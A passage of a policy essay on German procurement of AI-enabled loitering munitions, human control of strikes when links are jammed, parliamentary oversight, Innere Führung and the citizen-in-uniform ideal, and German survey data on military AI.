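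A customer can choose the stricter setting. Fiorenza's *Ukraine conflict* reports that Brünjes told journalists in July 2025 that Ukraine would not use the drone's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian targets such as kindergartens. Ukraine was commendably cautious at the time, but the protection came from the customer's rules, so Ukraine or another customer could switch the function on.

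Later updates make the settings harder to track. According to Table.Media's *How the Bundeswehr wants to keep its combat drones up to date* (2026), the German defence ministry wanted an innovation clause in its contracts to keep the drones technically current for years. A position paper in the Bundestag's lobby register, *Innovationsfreundliche Beschaffung und “aktive” Lagerhaltung von Loitering Munition für die Bundeswehr*, proposes buying loitering munitions together with automated updates. Updates can correct a model that mistakes farm trailers for launchers, but they can also change the settings. The ministry already requires validation of new versions. A contract could also forbid any change to the confirmation step without the Bundeswehr's written consent.

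### Which promises an outsider can check

Some of the firms' promises are about the machine's design, some are about the customer's rules for using it, and some are about who may buy it.

| Promise | What it concerns | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The drone waits until a person confirms the target | Design | A tester who withholds the confirmation and cuts the link |
| Democracies can understand and audit the technology | Design | A government with access to the code and the models |
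| Western armed forces keep a person in the loop | Customer's rules | The customer's parliament, if it can see the rules |
| Ukraine does without automatic target recognition | Customer's rules | Ukraine |
| Only democracies may buy | Buyers | Anyone, as far as sales become public |

The promise about buyers is the easiest for the public to check, but it has the least to do with human control. According to Contrary Research, Helsing first used the *Economist*'s Democracy Index, which did not measure the moral standards a country keeps to in war. The company now has its own guidelines and holds ethics workshops for its staff, and the founders make the final decision. The United States and Britain would have passed any reasonable test of democracy in March 2003, when Major Pfaff refused to support their attack on Iraq.

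The German state also checks such exports, because they need a licence. AfD members of parliament asked how Germany would prevent drone software developed under strict rules at home from being used for fully autonomous warfare abroad, for example after an update. In printed paper 21/5169, the federal government replied that it decides on each export individually and considers the intended use in the receiving country. That helps at the time of sale, but the government did not explain how it would deal with later updates.

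### What the Bundestag attached to the contracts

On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved first contracts of about 268 million euros each for the HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026) calls this a remarkable turnaround for a parliament that had long hesitated to arm drones. A contract for Rheinmetall's FV-014 followed on 15 April, worth 300 million euros according to Shephard Media's *Bundeswehr launches loitering munition spending spree with $2.16 billion unassigned* (2026). The ministry wanted three suppliers partly in case one never reached series production, according to Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*. The drones will go first to the brigade in Lithuania.

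The committee limited the ministry's plans, which would have allowed up to 4.3 billion euros for Helsing and Stark together. DroneXL (2026) reports that members capped the framework at one billion euros per company, required a new vote for any spending above that, and obliged the ministry to report to them. The government can also cancel if a drone fails its qualification tests. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* uses the term "control-by-instalment" for the committee's veto over the scale of procurement, which it considers more important than the large sums involved.

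These conditions all concern money, reporting and technical maturity. Neither Defense News nor DroneXL mentions a condition about who approves an attack or what a drone does without a link. The public dispute before the vote was about Peter Thiel, an American investor who owns less than 10 per cent of Stark. Asking who owns an arms company was reasonable, but the answer does not help Behrens.

A committee member could reply that the committee decides on budgets and that the ministry's AI concept and legal reviews deal with control. That is a fair division of labour, but the concept did not take effect until six weeks after the committee had approved the first two contracts.

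Qualification has since advanced, and by mid-November both the HX-2 and the Virtus had hit hard targets with live warheads, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). So far the Bundeswehr has firmly ordered only the munitions it needs for qualification, because the Bundestag allows series purchases only once that is complete. Höller's *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (2026) reports that the procurement office still plans first deliveries and troop training before the end of the year. The hits are good evidence about guidance and warheads, but not about whether operators notice a family.

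### Trials and use in Ukraine

In German trials in October 2025 all 17 HX-2 flights succeeded, while Stark's Virtus missed in all four attempts in trials with British and German forces, according to DroneXL. Seventeen successes are encouraging but not conclusive, since a drone that fails on one flight in ten would still complete 17 in a row about one time in six. Stark defended its approach as disciplined experimentation. The company had also flown more than a dozen successful missions in Kenya, according to a source close to the matter cited in Militarnyi's *Drone startup Stark clarifies reports on UK and German army trials*. The Virtus later succeeded with live warheads, which suggests that at least some of the faults could be fixed.

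Accounts from Ukraine are less favourable to Helsing. Pflüger (2026), who opposes the purchase, quotes the newspaper *Die Welt* on one Ukrainian unit in which about 40 per cent of missions ended in a hit or a near miss. Nearly a fifth of the unit's drones crashed at launch or were lost through jamming or defects. He also quotes a Bloomberg report that the model lacked AI components it was supposed to have, and that jamming near the front cut the drones off from their operators. DroneXL mentions a briefing from Kyiv that gave a hit rate of 36 per cent under jamming. Helsing denied the claims about setbacks and told Bloomberg that the first documented hit rates were encouraging and that it was too early to draw conclusions.

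If the AI components really were missing, these figures are weak evidence of how the finished drone copes with jamming. They still matter for human control. Behrens approves the target, but a near miss beside a barn may kill the people he was trying to spare. Crews who keep losing drones to jamming will also want software that can operate without a crew.

### Source code, training data and the question of recall

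The government knows more about these machines than the public does, and members of parliament have asked it for details. In late 2024 the AfD parliamentary group asked about 4,000 AI drones from Helsing that Germany was funding for Ukraine. Among other things, it asked whether an attack could be aborted before impact, and whether a person or the drone's program would do this.

In its reply, *Zum möglichen Einsatz von KI-Drohnen aus deutscher Ko-Produktion in der Ukraine* (2025, printed paper 20/14564), the Bundesregierung declined to answer that question because the answer would reveal Ukrainian capabilities. It said that no German authority had helped program the software and that Ukraine was responsible for using the drones lawfully. It was nevertheless sure that the drones were not lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), because they were not entirely outside human control.

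The secrecy is defensible, because if Russia knew that a drone turned away whenever it lost its link, it would know that jamming works. But what the drone does without a link also determines whether a person still controls the attack, so the public has to take the government's classification on trust. Members of parliament could learn the answer in a confidential session without helping Russia.

In April 2026 the German government had to answer questions about drones that the Bundeswehr was testing or buying. Question 6 was whether the Bundeswehr requires firms such as Helsing or Rheinmetall to disclose their source code to rule out hidden functions. The government answered that it relies on national security and technological sovereignty and makes contractual provision for key technologies. This could mean that the government has the code, can demand it in an emergency, or neither.

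Inspectors could see from the code whether an attack can begin without a confirmation and which setting allows it. They would have to test the trained model on pictures of farms to learn how often the drone mistakes a trailer for a launcher, because that depends on the model and cannot be read from the code. Helsing says it wants to make its technology auditable for democracies, so the government could have said whether it had taken up the offer.

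In question 15, the members asked whether the training data of firms such as Helsing and Stark are stored and controlled within Germany or flow to clouds outside the EU. The government answered that the servers are in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. Its answer leaves open who controls the data and whether they include enough pictures of farmyards. Under question 3, the government said that it influences the training of AI through its contracts, so it could require such pictures.

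### Deterrence and its critics

The firms argue mainly that their weapons would help deter Russia. Köhler says large numbers of HX-2s along a border could shield against invading land forces, and Scherf says NATO urgently needs such technology on its eastern flank. Stark's chief executive, Uwe Horstmann, says his company's contract contributes to deterrence. The war in Ukraine supports this argument, since drones have made large stretches of the front too dangerous for soldiers to enter. A government that expects the same in Lithuania has a reason not to attack, and if it doesn't attack, nobody has to judge a strike on a farm. The German government agrees that credible deterrence, including with AI-supported loitering munitions, is essential.

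Helsing also argues on ethical grounds that democracies concerned about how such weapons work cannot leave their development to others, because they would then have to accept other people's choices. This argument is persuasive because the Bundeswehr can ask a company in Munich to widen the picture on Behrens's screen, and a contract gives it some power to insist.

Scherf also says that jamming had threatened operators' ability to act and that the HX-2 restores it. He is right about a drone that finishes an approved dive. If the drone chooses its target after the link has failed, it restores the army's ability to act but not Behrens's. Deterrence does not obviously require drones to choose their own targets, since a Russian planner fears losing tanks whoever approves the strikes. Requiring human approval would prevent many hits only if jamming were so heavy that approval became impossible.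 In that case deterrence and human control do conflict, and firms that promise "full human control" give no hint of which they would sacrifice.

Critics think the decision came too easily. Pflüger complains that the Bundeswehr is buying the drones without the ethical criteria that were central to the debate about armed drones in 2020 and 2021. The government's answers partly support him. When the AfD members asked what the government had learned from the long dispute over arming drones, it replied that AI-supported weapons were necessary for defence and referred to its assurance that the Bundeswehr obeys the law. However, the AI concept has since provided criteria for human control.

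The civil liberties group Aktion Freiheit statt Angst objects in *Why does my rambling from yesterday bother me?* (2026) that the drones are purely offensive, whereas the Basic Law allows the Bundeswehr only to defend. This argument is weak, because a brigade that defends Lithuania has to destroy the invader's tanks. The group's stronger argument is that these drones must kill, since they are not supposed to return. If a drone cannot come back, an operator who rejects a strike wastes it, which creates a small but constant pressure to approve. Stark says the Virtus can land and fly again in training. If an armed one can do so too, Behrens can reject a strike without wasting the drone.

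The budget committee can still ask about such things, because it has to vote again before spending passes the cap. By then the brigade will have had the drones for some time. Committee members could demand to see a test, behind closed doors if necessary, in which the link fails before the operator has confirmed the target.

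## Automated forces and the democratic purpose of the citizen in uniform

The budget committee can limit how many drones the Bundeswehr buys, but the reformers of the 1950s did not want democracy to depend on committees alone. They also wanted soldiers who would refuse to act against it. Defenders of the citizen in uniform expect the ideal to do at least four things for a democracy:

- keep the army from becoming a separate caste with loyalties of its own
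- make any illegal use of force depend on many people, some of whom may refuse
- give voters a personal stake in war, because they or their relatives would have to fight it
- carry knowledge of the army back into society when soldiers return to civilian life

The doctrine supports some of these more than others. The defence ministry names integration into society as an aim, and the legal duty to refuse criminal orders makes illegal force harder to organise. The voters' stake came mostly from conscription, which Germany suspended in 2011. But all four work best when an army needs many people, and automated weapons reduce that need.

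### An army apart from society

*Vom Gestern ins Heute nach Morgen* is a debate between Peter Tauber, a former state secretary in the defence ministry, and the military historian Sönke Neitzel. Neitzel says the founders aimed to minimise the difference between army and republic.

Automation could strengthen or weaken the ties between the armed forces and society. If a drone crew of six replaces an infantry company, the crew might work from a base in Germany, go home in the evening and coach a football team. They would probably meet more civilians than soldiers who spend months in a camp do. But they could not talk about most of their work, and politicians could easily forget such a small group of specialists.

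Some of the influence soldiers lose would also pass to people who are not soldiers. An engineer who decides what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator affects more attacks than any corporal. Nobody has trained him in Innere Führung, and he cannot take a complaint to the parliamentary commissioner as Corporal Behrens can. A closed group of people who understand the weapons could therefore form partly outside the Bundeswehr, where the doctrine does not apply.

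### Five hundred people or twenty

Suppose a chancellor who has lost an election orders the army to seal off the Reichstag building so that the new parliament cannot meet. The operation takes 500 soldiers with ordinary equipment, including drivers, guards, radio operators and cooks, but only twenty with armed ground robots and drones. Taking part would be a crime, so every soldier involved would be obliged to refuse.

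Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of warning a journalist or a member of parliament beforehand, independently of the others. With 500 people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99.3 per cent. With 20 people, it is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

| Chance that any one person gives a warning | 500 people | 60 people | 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 39% | 6% | 2% |
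| 1% | 99.3% | 45% | 18% |
| 5% | Almost 100% | 95% | 64% |

The comparison overstates the chance of a warning in the larger operation, because most of the 500 people may not know what they are contributing to. A driver who takes soldiers to Berlin may think it is an exercise. If only 60 people understand the plan, the chance of a warning falls to 45 per cent. People also influence each other, so if everyone in a unit trusts the same popular major, their decisions about whether to give a warning are not independent.

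On the other hand, the chancellor can choose twenty people far more carefully than 500. If he finds twenty loyalists who each have only a 0.1 per cent chance of giving a warning, he will almost certainly surprise parliament. Being able to select them so carefully may matter more than needing fewer people, since any sizable army contains twenty fanatics.

Someone trying to seize power needs the cooperation of civilians as well as soldiers. In March 1920 troops occupied Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, which collapsed within days, largely because workers went on strike and many officials refused to serve the new rulers. With armed robots in place of soldiers, a usurper would still need people to run the ministries and the railways.

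### War without a personal stake

Voters may agree to a war more readily if machines do most of the fighting and few families have anyone at the front. This is a reasonable fear, and parliament should therefore examine a war especially carefully when it puts few German lives at risk. The government should not keep soldiers in danger to make voters pay attention, because it would then be using them as a means of political education.

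Distance had weakened voters' stake in Germany's military missions long before automation. General Ansgar Meyer makes this point in *Innere Führung in der Zeitenwende* (Wöhrle-Chon, 2025), the report of a conference that two Bundeswehr institutes held in Potsdam on 3 and 4 December 2024. He writes that Germans followed the missions of the past twenty years with "friendly disinterest" (translated), and that only soldiers and those close to them felt the effects. He expects a threat to NATO's eastern flank to affect Germany directly, because the country is a transport hub and would be a priority target. Voters would have a stake in a war there however much of the fighting was automated. Automation therefore weakens their stake most in distant wars that Germany chooses to join.

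Automation could also reduce what society knows about its army. According to the Wehrbeauftragter des Deutschen Bundestages, 112,578 of the 184,194 active soldiers at the end of 2025 were serving for a fixed term. Most of these come from civilian jobs and later return to them. A former sergeant can tell her family or her local party branch what the official account of a mission leaves out. If secret software chose the targets, she will know less about how the army fought, and she may not be allowed to repeat what she does know. Neitzel already complains that few people outside the forces really understand them.

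### The argument that automation hollows out the ideal

Together these effects make an argument against heavy automation that would hold even if every single strike were lawful:

1. The citizen in uniform protects democracy because the state cannot use force without people who understand what they are doing and may refuse.
2. Automation lets the state use the same force with fewer such people, and choose them more carefully.
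3. The law, the oath and the lessons on Innere Führung can all stay the same while this happens.
4. So the ideal can lose its protective effect without anyone abolishing it.

Neitzel fears that digitalisation will take decisions away from soldiers, and that the forces trust them less even as they train them better. As a small early example, he says that the Bundeswehr used drones in Afghanistan to check whether its vehicles were keeping the right distance from each other. Tauber replies in the same debate that Innere Führung, strictly speaking, takes place only between people, so AI affects only part of it. This is true of how a captain treats her company, but it does not address what happens if the company has shrunk to a handful of operators.

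Defenders of automation can point out that parliament and the courts still decide, which is a good answer when the government respects these institutions. The Bundestag must approve armed missions abroad, and at the end of 2025, 977 soldiers were serving in nine missions it had mandated. But a mandate sets a maximum number of soldiers, and that number is a less useful measure of a mission when fifty people can operate a thousand drones. Parliament could also limit the number of armed machines and decide whether they may attack without approval. The answer fails against the chancellor at the Reichstag, because he aims to stop parliament from meeting, and only the people he needs for the operation could still stop him.

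Another reply is that when fewer people are involved, each bears more responsibility and knows it. A guard who refuses to help seal off the Reichstag is one of 500, and the chancellor can do without him. If only two of the twenty operators can start the control software, and both must be present, either may be able to stop the operation by refusing. They also cannot tell themselves that their part is too small to matter. This reply is strong where the operators are hard to replace. The Bundeswehr could ensure that they are by requiring several people from different units to approve the use of armed machines inside Germany. But whoever controls the software could remove this requirement, so the people who maintain the software should not answer to those who would give the order.

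Machines also keep logs, which would help a court punish an illegal strike abroad, and the prospect of punishment may deter some officers from ordering one. Logs are much less useful against a coup, because whoever wins controls the records. They also don't replace a soldier's ability to refuse to take part.

### Did such soldiers ever exist?

Automation can weaken the ideal of the citizen in uniform only if that ideal described real soldiers in the first place. Neitzel calls Innere Führung one of the Bundeswehr's great myths. Veterans of Afghanistan have told him that they had no idea what it was, and they attributed their restraint to what they had learned from their parents, at school or in a sports club. Neitzel suspects that the Bundeswehr would have turned out much the same without the doctrine, because the society around it had changed. He also cites surveys from 1962 in which most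 staff officers liked Innere Führung, although all of them had served in the Wehrmacht. The non-commissioned officers disliked it, although none of them had served there. He concludes that age mattered more than a Wehrmacht past.

Tauber thinks this account is too black and white. He compares the doctrine to grammar, which people can use correctly without being able to explain it. The comparison is fair, but it makes his claim hard to test, since even a soldier who behaves well without having heard of Innere Führung would count as evidence for it.

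German restraint in Afghanistan is weak evidence for Innere Führung because there are other explanations for it. Patenge, in *Innere Führung as an attempt to answer the question of (military) force*, treats the restraint as evidence of the doctrine's ethical success. Neitzel objects that the Germans could hold back because they fought in skirmishes, not battles, and left the killing of selected enemies to the Americans. Tauber attributes the restraint to politicians who feared the reaction at home.

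Elmar Wiesendahl, formerly of the Bundeswehr's command and staff college, believes in the ideal of the citizen in uniform and thinks the forces are abandoning it. He distinguishes two schools of thought, which he calls "Athens" and "Sparta". In Athens, soldiers are citizens first, and the army shares the pluralism of society and exists to prevent war. Sparta centres the army on combat and the old soldierly virtues, and expects society to unite behind it. People don't have to belong wholly to one school. Patenge treats the two as ideal types and wants the Bundeswehr and society to discuss how much of Sparta the doctrine could absorb.

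According to a summary of his article *Bundeswehr Without Cohesion*, Wiesendahl warned that the leadership kept repeating the official ideal while soldiers back from combat missions created their own, the professional fighter with a special morality. At the Potsdam conference he went further, accusing the leadership of having adopted Sparta as its model since 2023. He objects to official guidelines that call for success in high-intensity combat and want a new readiness for defence to spread from the Bundeswehr into society. In his view, this gets integration backwards, because the army should adapt to a free society. He predicts that civilians will not accept the change and that the army will become isolated.

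Gerhard Kümmel, another speaker in Potsdam, answered that readiness for war and Innere Führung are compatible. He noted that Baudissin himself told a parliamentary committee in 1954 that soldiers should help prevent war through the highest degree of *Kriegstüchtigkeit*, or fitness for war. This answers the complaint about the word, but not the worry about who adapts to whom, which Kümmel partly shares. He thinks the public has come to believe that the defence minister cares more about fitness for war than about Innere Führung, although his only evidence is a Google search that found far more pages about fitness for war. Some participants called for more focus on war, and others strongly disagreed. The panel also questioned whether Innere Führung was really part of soldiers' daily lives.

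Both critics give reasons to be careful with the comparison of 500 people and twenty. If Wiesendahl is right about combat troops, 500 of them may share one outlook and behave more like a few people than like many. But if Neitzel is right that soldiers hold back because of what they learned from families, schools and clubs, the case against automation becomes stronger. The army could then drop the lessons on Innere Führung and lose little, but it would lose that restraint if it replaced the soldiers with machines.

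### More soldiers as well as more machines

The Bundeswehr is meant to grow, though. A military service law that the Bundestag passed in December 2025 aims for 255,000 to 270,000 active soldiers in 2035 and at least 200,000 reservists from 2033, compared with between 70,000 and 80,000 reservists in 2026. Volunteers serve for six to eleven months or sign up for longer as regular soldiers. Men born in 2008 or later have to fill in a questionnaire and attend a medical examination, but nobody has to serve. Parliament would have to pass another law to bring back conscription, and could then let a lottery decide whom the army calls up.

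Early reports disagreed about how well the new military service was working. Ferstl (2026), in *Der freiwillige Wehrdienst ist bei den jungen Deutschen out*, called the number of recruits sobering, after about 300,000 people nearing 18 had received letters in January. The ministry was pleased with the first half-year and had 530 people firmly scheduled to serve, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Neuer Wehrdienst sorgt für mehr Bundeswehr-Bewerber*. The first compulsory examinations then began for hundreds of young men, and ntv's *Bundeswehr beginnt mit Pflicht-Musterungen* (2026) gives July 2027 as the planned nationwide start. In November, Defence Minister Pistorius said the forces were exceeding the law's target and did not need conscription for now, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Pistorius sieht Personalplanung der Bundeswehr auf gutem Weg* (2026). The forces have grown strongly since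 January, but the Reservistenverband asks in *Generation Neuer Wehrdienst* whether the new service deserves the credit.

The government also wants to make the reserve more reliable. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Reserve* (2026), a bill of 14 August, plans for 460,000 soldiers in all, including the 200,000 reservists. It calls reservists citizens in uniform "in the best sense" (translated), because they bring civilian experience into the army and speak for the army at home. The bill would let the Bundeswehr call up people with between one and four years' service for up to four weeks a year and no more than six months in total. The Bundeswehr could also require those with more than a year's service to go to another NATO or EU country, such as Lithuania, though generally not on an armed mission.

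A larger reserve helps keep soldiers from becoming a separate caste, and it gives more families a stake in war. Whether it also spreads knowledge and makes illegal force harder depends on where the new people work, because a Bundeswehr of 460,000 soldiers could still leave its most powerful weapons to twenty of them. Suppose Behrens leaves after three years, becomes a teacher and returns to his drone unit for four weeks every year. Within the limits of secrecy, he can tell his colleagues what approving a strike is like. He may also find it easier to refuse an order, because his career no longer depends on the colonel's opinion of him. A volunteer who spends six months guarding an ammunition depot learns little about automated weapons, and nobody needs his cooperation to launch one.

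Tauber favours a militia-like system with a larger reserve, and he wants to automate the oversized staffs so that hundreds of people can go back to carrying a weapon or crewing a vehicle. This use of automation would help by moving people closer to the fighting, where they can see what the army does.

### What Germans say about military AI

The public is more willing to support a larger army than to join one. Kümmel reports that in 2024, 58 per cent of Germans wanted more soldiers, up from 39 per cent in 2021. Public opinion on automated weapons is less settled.

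*Die Einschläge kommen näher* (Masuhr and Schaal, 2026) evaluates a survey from the Bundeswehr's university in Hamburg and an affiliated think tank. The polling firm Civey questioned about 2,500 people nationwide between August and December 2025. It recruited them online and used quotas and weighting to make the sample resemble the adult population. Because the sample was not random, the stated error of 2.5 percentage points may understate the real uncertainty.

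| Statement or question | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| People should keep control of AI systems | 87% | Not stated |
| Soldiers' lives should come before doubts about autonomous systems | 76% | 4% |
| It must be possible to trace how AI reached a decision | 73% | Not stated |
| Using AI in autonomous weapon systems (such as drones) | 27% | 41% |

Masuhr and Schaal see a paradox in these answers, because people want the protection that autonomy offers and also want full control over it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 63 per cent agreed with both statements, since 87 and 76 per cent together exceed 100 by 63. But the two views are compatible. Someone who wants a remote-controlled robot to clear mines, for example, wants to spare soldiers and keep a human in charge. The two wishes conflict when keeping a human in charge puts soldiers at risk, as it does when the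 enemy jams Behrens's link.

The wording also affected the answers. The statement about soldiers' lives mentions the people autonomy would save but not the people it might kill. Masuhr and Schaal want researchers to ask about civilians too in further studies. "Human control" can mean approving each strike or only limiting the mission beforehand, so almost anyone can agree with it. The phrase "autonomous weapon systems (such as drones)" may have led some people to reject drones in general, most of which are not autonomous. When the question instead mentioned lethal decisions by the machine, opposition rose and support fell by about ten points each. Yet only a quarter of respondents thought Germany should ban AI in weapons altogether.

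Other surveys show a similar pattern. Masuhr and Schaal cite one by the TÜV association of technical inspectors, in which 81 per cent wanted humans to bear clear final responsibility and 41 per cent accepted partly autonomous systems. In a poll for Politico, 47 per cent preferred human decisions and 33 per cent favoured AI systems. The question mentioned that AI systems are not very transparent and that humans are slow. The caution extends beyond weapons. In the Hamburg survey, 49 per cent welcomed AI that helps doctors make a diagnosis, but 43 per cent opposed letting it decide about life support.

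These figures are good evidence that Germans want human control, but not of how much they want. A better survey question would describe a specific case, such as whether a drone that has lost its link may attack a rocket launcher beside a farm where people might still live, if German soldiers would otherwise have to risk their lives to stop the launcher. Researchers could then vary the details of the farm, the number of soldiers at risk and the time since a person last saw the target.

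Masuhr and Schaal add that public surveys are weak evidence of what soldiers would accept. Hofstetter's ten officers all supported using AI, but ten is too small a sample to represent 184,000 soldiers. The crews now testing loitering munitions in Lithuania would be good people to ask, preferably without their commander present.

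## Does Innere Führung limit military AI or justify it?

Most people in the Hamburg survey wanted humans to keep control of AI, and German officials often point to Innere Führung in reply. Their reply is reassuring only if the doctrine changes what the Bundeswehr buys, builds or does.

### What would count as a limit

Innere Führung limits military AI if it causes at least one of the following:

- The Bundeswehr turns down a system that it could have had.
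- Engineers change a design.
- A purchase has to wait.
- Someone has a duty and faces a penalty for neglecting it.
- A soldier who refuses to take part has protection.

The doctrine merely justifies military AI if people cite it but it doesn't change the result. For example, the Bundeswehr might buy a drone that waits for human approval because every NATO customer wants that feature, and a general might then present the drone as a product of Innere Führung. The drone does fit the doctrine, so the general is not lying, but a listener would be wrong to think the doctrine had added a safeguard beyond the human approval.

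One rough check is to delete the words "Innere Führung" from a document and ask whether anyone would then have to act differently. If not, the phrase probably has no practical effect there. The check can miss the doctrine's influence, though, since officers who absorbed it as cadets may act on it without mentioning it.

### Armed drones, 2020 to 2022

For years German politicians argued about whether to arm the Heron TP, a drone the Bundeswehr leases from Israel. A crew on the ground flies it by remote control, and it can circle for more than 30 hours, according to DW's *No armed drones for the German army — for now* (2020). The 2013 coalition agreement, quoted in Pletsch's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), promised a careful legal and ethical examination before Germany bought new kinds of weapons. The 2018 agreement left the decision to the Bundestag, again after a detailed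 appraisal. The Max-Planck-Institut für ausländisches öffentliches Recht und Völkerrecht's *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung* advised parliament that neither international nor constitutional law specifically forbids buying armed drones.

The defence ministry (BMVg) set out its case for arming drones in *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* (3 July 2020). Its best example is an attack in Kunduz on 31 August 2019, when German soldiers watched through an unarmed drone as the Taliban set up a rocket position and fired eight rockets at the German camp. Four landed inside but injured no soldiers, because the drone had made a warning possible. An armed drone could have attacked the launchers at once.

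The ministry added fifteen principles for using such drones. Pilots would work in the area of operations. Outside self-defence, a strike would generally need approval from a military decision-maker, usually a staff officer or above, with a legal adviser's help. The more likely a strike was to harm civilians, the higher the level that would have to decide. Soldiers who broke the rules would face disciplinary action and, if they were suspected of a crime, the public prosecutor. These duties carry penalties, so they pass one of the tests for a limit. But the ministry never mentions Innere Führung in the report, even in its section on ethics, and relies instead on the law, parliament's mandates and the rules of engagement.

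Some critics of armed drones feared that pilots far from danger would develop a "PlayStation mentality" and kill too easily. Franke and Scheidt (2020), in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte*, reply that an operator who has internalised the values of Innere Führung should not, and must not, become a trigger-happy desk warrior. Their reply describes what the Bundeswehr expects of its pilots and assumes that the teaching works.

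Franke and Scheidt's evidence points to other causes of restraint. British drone pilots in Afghanistan, who had not been taught Innere Führung, used their weapons on only 7 per cent of flights. A German pilot who had flown both drones and Tornado jets said that he had a feeling for a man after watching him from a drone for ten minutes, whereas in a Tornado he had three seconds to recognise a target. British missions also caused far fewer civilian deaths on average than American drone strikes in Pakistan, a difference Franke and Scheidt attribute to Britain's policy of avoiding all civilian casualties. Clear political instructions and time to observe the target seem to explain the restraint at least as well as Innere Führung does.

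In December 2020 the Social Democrats (SPD), the junior partner in Angela Merkel's government, blocked the plan. Their parliamentary leader, Rolf Mützenich, said the promised debate had not yet taken place, according to *German Government Coalition In Turmoil* (2020), an account by the campaign group World BEYOND War. Their defence expert, Fritz Felgentreu, resigned from his position over the decision. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) describes the defence minister, Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, as furious. She said Germany was negligently putting soldiers' lives at risk.

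The Greens, then in opposition, went further than the SPD. Their *Keine Bewaffnung von Drohnen* (Göring-Eckardt and Hofreiter, 2020) called on the government not to buy or use armed drones, because other states had mostly used them unlawfully and helped destabilise whole regions. Frey (2021), in *Kampfdrohnen!?*, wanted churches and the peace movement to protest. None of these reasons depends on Innere Führung, though other opponents may have invoked it.

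The SPD then set up a project group, which concluded in October 2021 that Germany could consider arming the drones, though two members disagreed (SPD, 2021). The group rejected extralegal killings and fully automated drones, and wanted the government to publish a binding concept for the use of armed drones. Each parliamentary mandate would have to permit them explicitly. The people deciding on a strike would have to be in the area of operations, because otherwise they could not realistically judge the danger to soldiers and civilians.

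That last condition is consistent with Baudissin's ideas, but the SPD's recommendations do not name Innere Führung. The ministry had already planned to station pilots in the area as a general rule, and the SPD wanted no exceptions. The SPD's demands mostly concerned how Germany would use the drones, so the delay mainly led to stricter proposed rules rather than changes to the drones themselves.

In November 2021 the SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats agreed to allow armed drones under "binding and transparent conditions" (Overt Defense, 2021). Less than a year earlier the Greens had wanted to renounce armed drones. Parliament approved the weapons in April 2022, about six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The policy changed three months before the invasion, so the war cannot have caused the change, but it must have made the final vote easier. Albrecht and Schmitz (2023),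 in *#DrohnenDebatte2022*, identify perceived security as a driver of the ethical debate.

The purchase was delayed by about sixteen months. The visible causes were a promise in a coalition agreement and the SPD's insistence on it nine months before an election. Ideas that belong to Innere Führung supported both sides, so the doctrine could add to the argument but not settle it. Experienced soldiers told the ministry that the ethical debate paid too little attention to the duty of care towards troops, while the SPD wanted decision-makers who knew the place they were striking.

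### Loitering munitions, 2026

Four years later, after much less argument, parliament approved weapons that can do much more without a pilot. Pflüger calls this an epochal break that took place with hardly any political debate. The budget committee voted on 25 February 2026, six weeks before the AI concept took effect. The war in Ukraine had a more obvious influence here. The Christian Democrats, then in opposition, called for a "drone army" in the CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Aufbau einer Drohnenarmee* (2024) because two years of fighting had shown how much drones were changing warfare. By 2026 they were governing with the SPD, whose defence minister, Boris Pistorius, asked for the money. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026) reports that Germany plans to buy tens of thousands.

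Officials may have considered human control despite the order of events. The law of war and the regulation on Innere Führung already applied, and officials may have worked from drafts of the concept. But if they had treated the doctrine as a condition for buying such weapons, they would first have had to settle what it requires when an operator's link fails. None of the committee's reported conditions dealt with that. The framework agreements run for seven years, according to DroneXL, so parliament could still attach conditions about control to later orders.

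A defender can fairly reply that the SPD wrote its 2021 conditions for missions abroad, which Germany chooses to join, whereas the brigade in Lithuania would be defending NATO territory. That is a good reason to move faster, and it also suggests that the threat determines how long Germany debates a weapon. The ministry calls the core of Innere Führung unchangeable, so that core cannot explain why Germany took years to arm five remotely piloted drones while thousands of more automated ones met so little resistance.

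### What the AI concept says about the doctrine

The BMVg's 2026 AI concept requires, in its ethics chapter, that the use of AI be consistent with the values, norms and principles of Innere Führung. The chapter does not explain who checks this or what happens to a system that does not comply.

In the next sentence the ministry requires planners to consider "changes of normative preference" (translated) in times of crisis and conflict, when people may judge right and wrong differently. The ministry adds that it must keep assessing its ethical principles and adapt them if necessary, in coordination with international law. It wants to keep up with technology and be able to face an enemy whose conduct is incompatible with German values.

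The sentence about preferences could be a warning that operators who would never approve a strike without checking it in peacetime may get used to doing so after a month under rocket fire. Planners who expect this can build in safeguards beforehand. The sentence could also be permission to relax the principles once an attack begins. The sentence about adapting to the enemy favours this second reading, although the reference to international law sets a minimum standard. This is an odd message to attach to Innere Führung. West Germany created the doctrine after an army had gone along with wartime crimes, so it ought to be firmest in a crisis. The ministry could settle the question by listing what no crisis may change, beginning with human dignity and the duty to refuse criminal orders.

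In an earlier passage, the BMVg tells officials to apply all the document's conditions with the guiding aim of enabling the responsible use of AI, not substantially restricting or delaying it. The words "responsible" and "substantially" leave room for caution, and delay can itself cost lives, a risk familiar to the soldiers in the camp at Kunduz. But the aim also covers the ethics chapter, so officials should apply Innere Führung without letting it restrict or delay the use of AI much. The BMVg also treats bans as a last resort and does not list ethics as a separate ground for adding national rules to allied ones.

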